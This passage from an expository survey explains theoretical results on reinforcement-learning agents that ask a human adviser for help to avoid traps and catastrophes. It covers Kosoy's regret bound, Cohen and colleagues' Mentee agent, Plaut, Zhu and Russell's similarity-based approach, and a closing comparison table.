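[ N⁶ · log N · (1/ε + A) · (b + 1) · (1 − γ) ]^(1/4).

Here b measures how much reward nonfatal errors lose, and it is closely related to the bias span, as an earlier section explained. Traps don't add to the bound because the adviser keeps the agent out of them. Total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring the other factors, a horizon of 100 million steps gives about one million units of regret and 100 delegations.

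The agent can end up much better than its adviser, since an adviser who chooses at random among safe actions may meet both conditions while earning far less than an optimal policy. The main weakness is that the bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, N. Ten times as many hypotheses make it more than 30 times as large.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments instead of a finite list of hypotheses. It lets an adviser take over when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. In the long run it performs at least as well as the adviser, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. An exact version would need unlimited computing power. Plaut and colleagues also class the reward guarantee among those that judge an agent relative to its own earlier errors, so it does not rule out the agent entering a trap along the way.

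An agent can also do without a list of hypotheses by relying on similarity between situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that tries only to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and can ask an adviser what to do in the current situation. They assume that advice that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, using the advice from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant.

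The usual regret guarantees are too weak for this problem because they only ensure that the average loss per step goes to zero. An average chance of catastrophe of 1/√T per step over T steps also goes to zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it is 1 percent per step, and the agent would almost certainly not survive. The agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the adviser's, therefore has to go to zero.

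Similarity alone is not enough for this. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that without further assumptions, an agent that asks the adviser on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the adviser never would. The agent can succeed if the adviser's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The agent guesses what the adviser would do, then looks for an earlier, similar situation where the adviser gave that answer, and asks the adviser if it finds none.

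In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to reward in MDPs with traps. They measure regret against the total reward the adviser would have earned from the same start, so it includes reward lost by entering a trap the adviser would have avoided, even if the agent acts as well as possible afterward. They split regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the adviser and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. If R is an upper bound on the total extra chance of catastrophe in the earlier problem, the first loss is at most T·R and the second at most R. Since R goes to zero as T grows, regret grows more slowly than T.

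If n numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and factors that do not depend on T. With n = 1, the average regret falls to 0.01 after about 100 million steps. With n = 10, it takes about 10⁴⁴ steps, because the agent has to ask about situations throughout a ten-dimensional space.

| Work | Environment | What the adviser must do | Standard the agent approaches |
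|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | One of N finite MDPs | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | The optimal policy |
| Cohen and colleagues | Any computable environment | Explore safely enough to be trusted | At least the adviser, in the long run |
| Plaut and colleagues | MDPs where similar states call for similar actions | Follow a policy from a learnable class | The adviser |

The adviser in the last row may be unsafe. If the adviser would choose the bad room, the agent may do the same without incurring any regret under this definition.

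Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to always recognising when a situation is unfamiliar, and nobody knows how to build a detector that does this. The agent also learns only from the adviser's answers and not from its own narrow escapes, whereas a person who has had food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.
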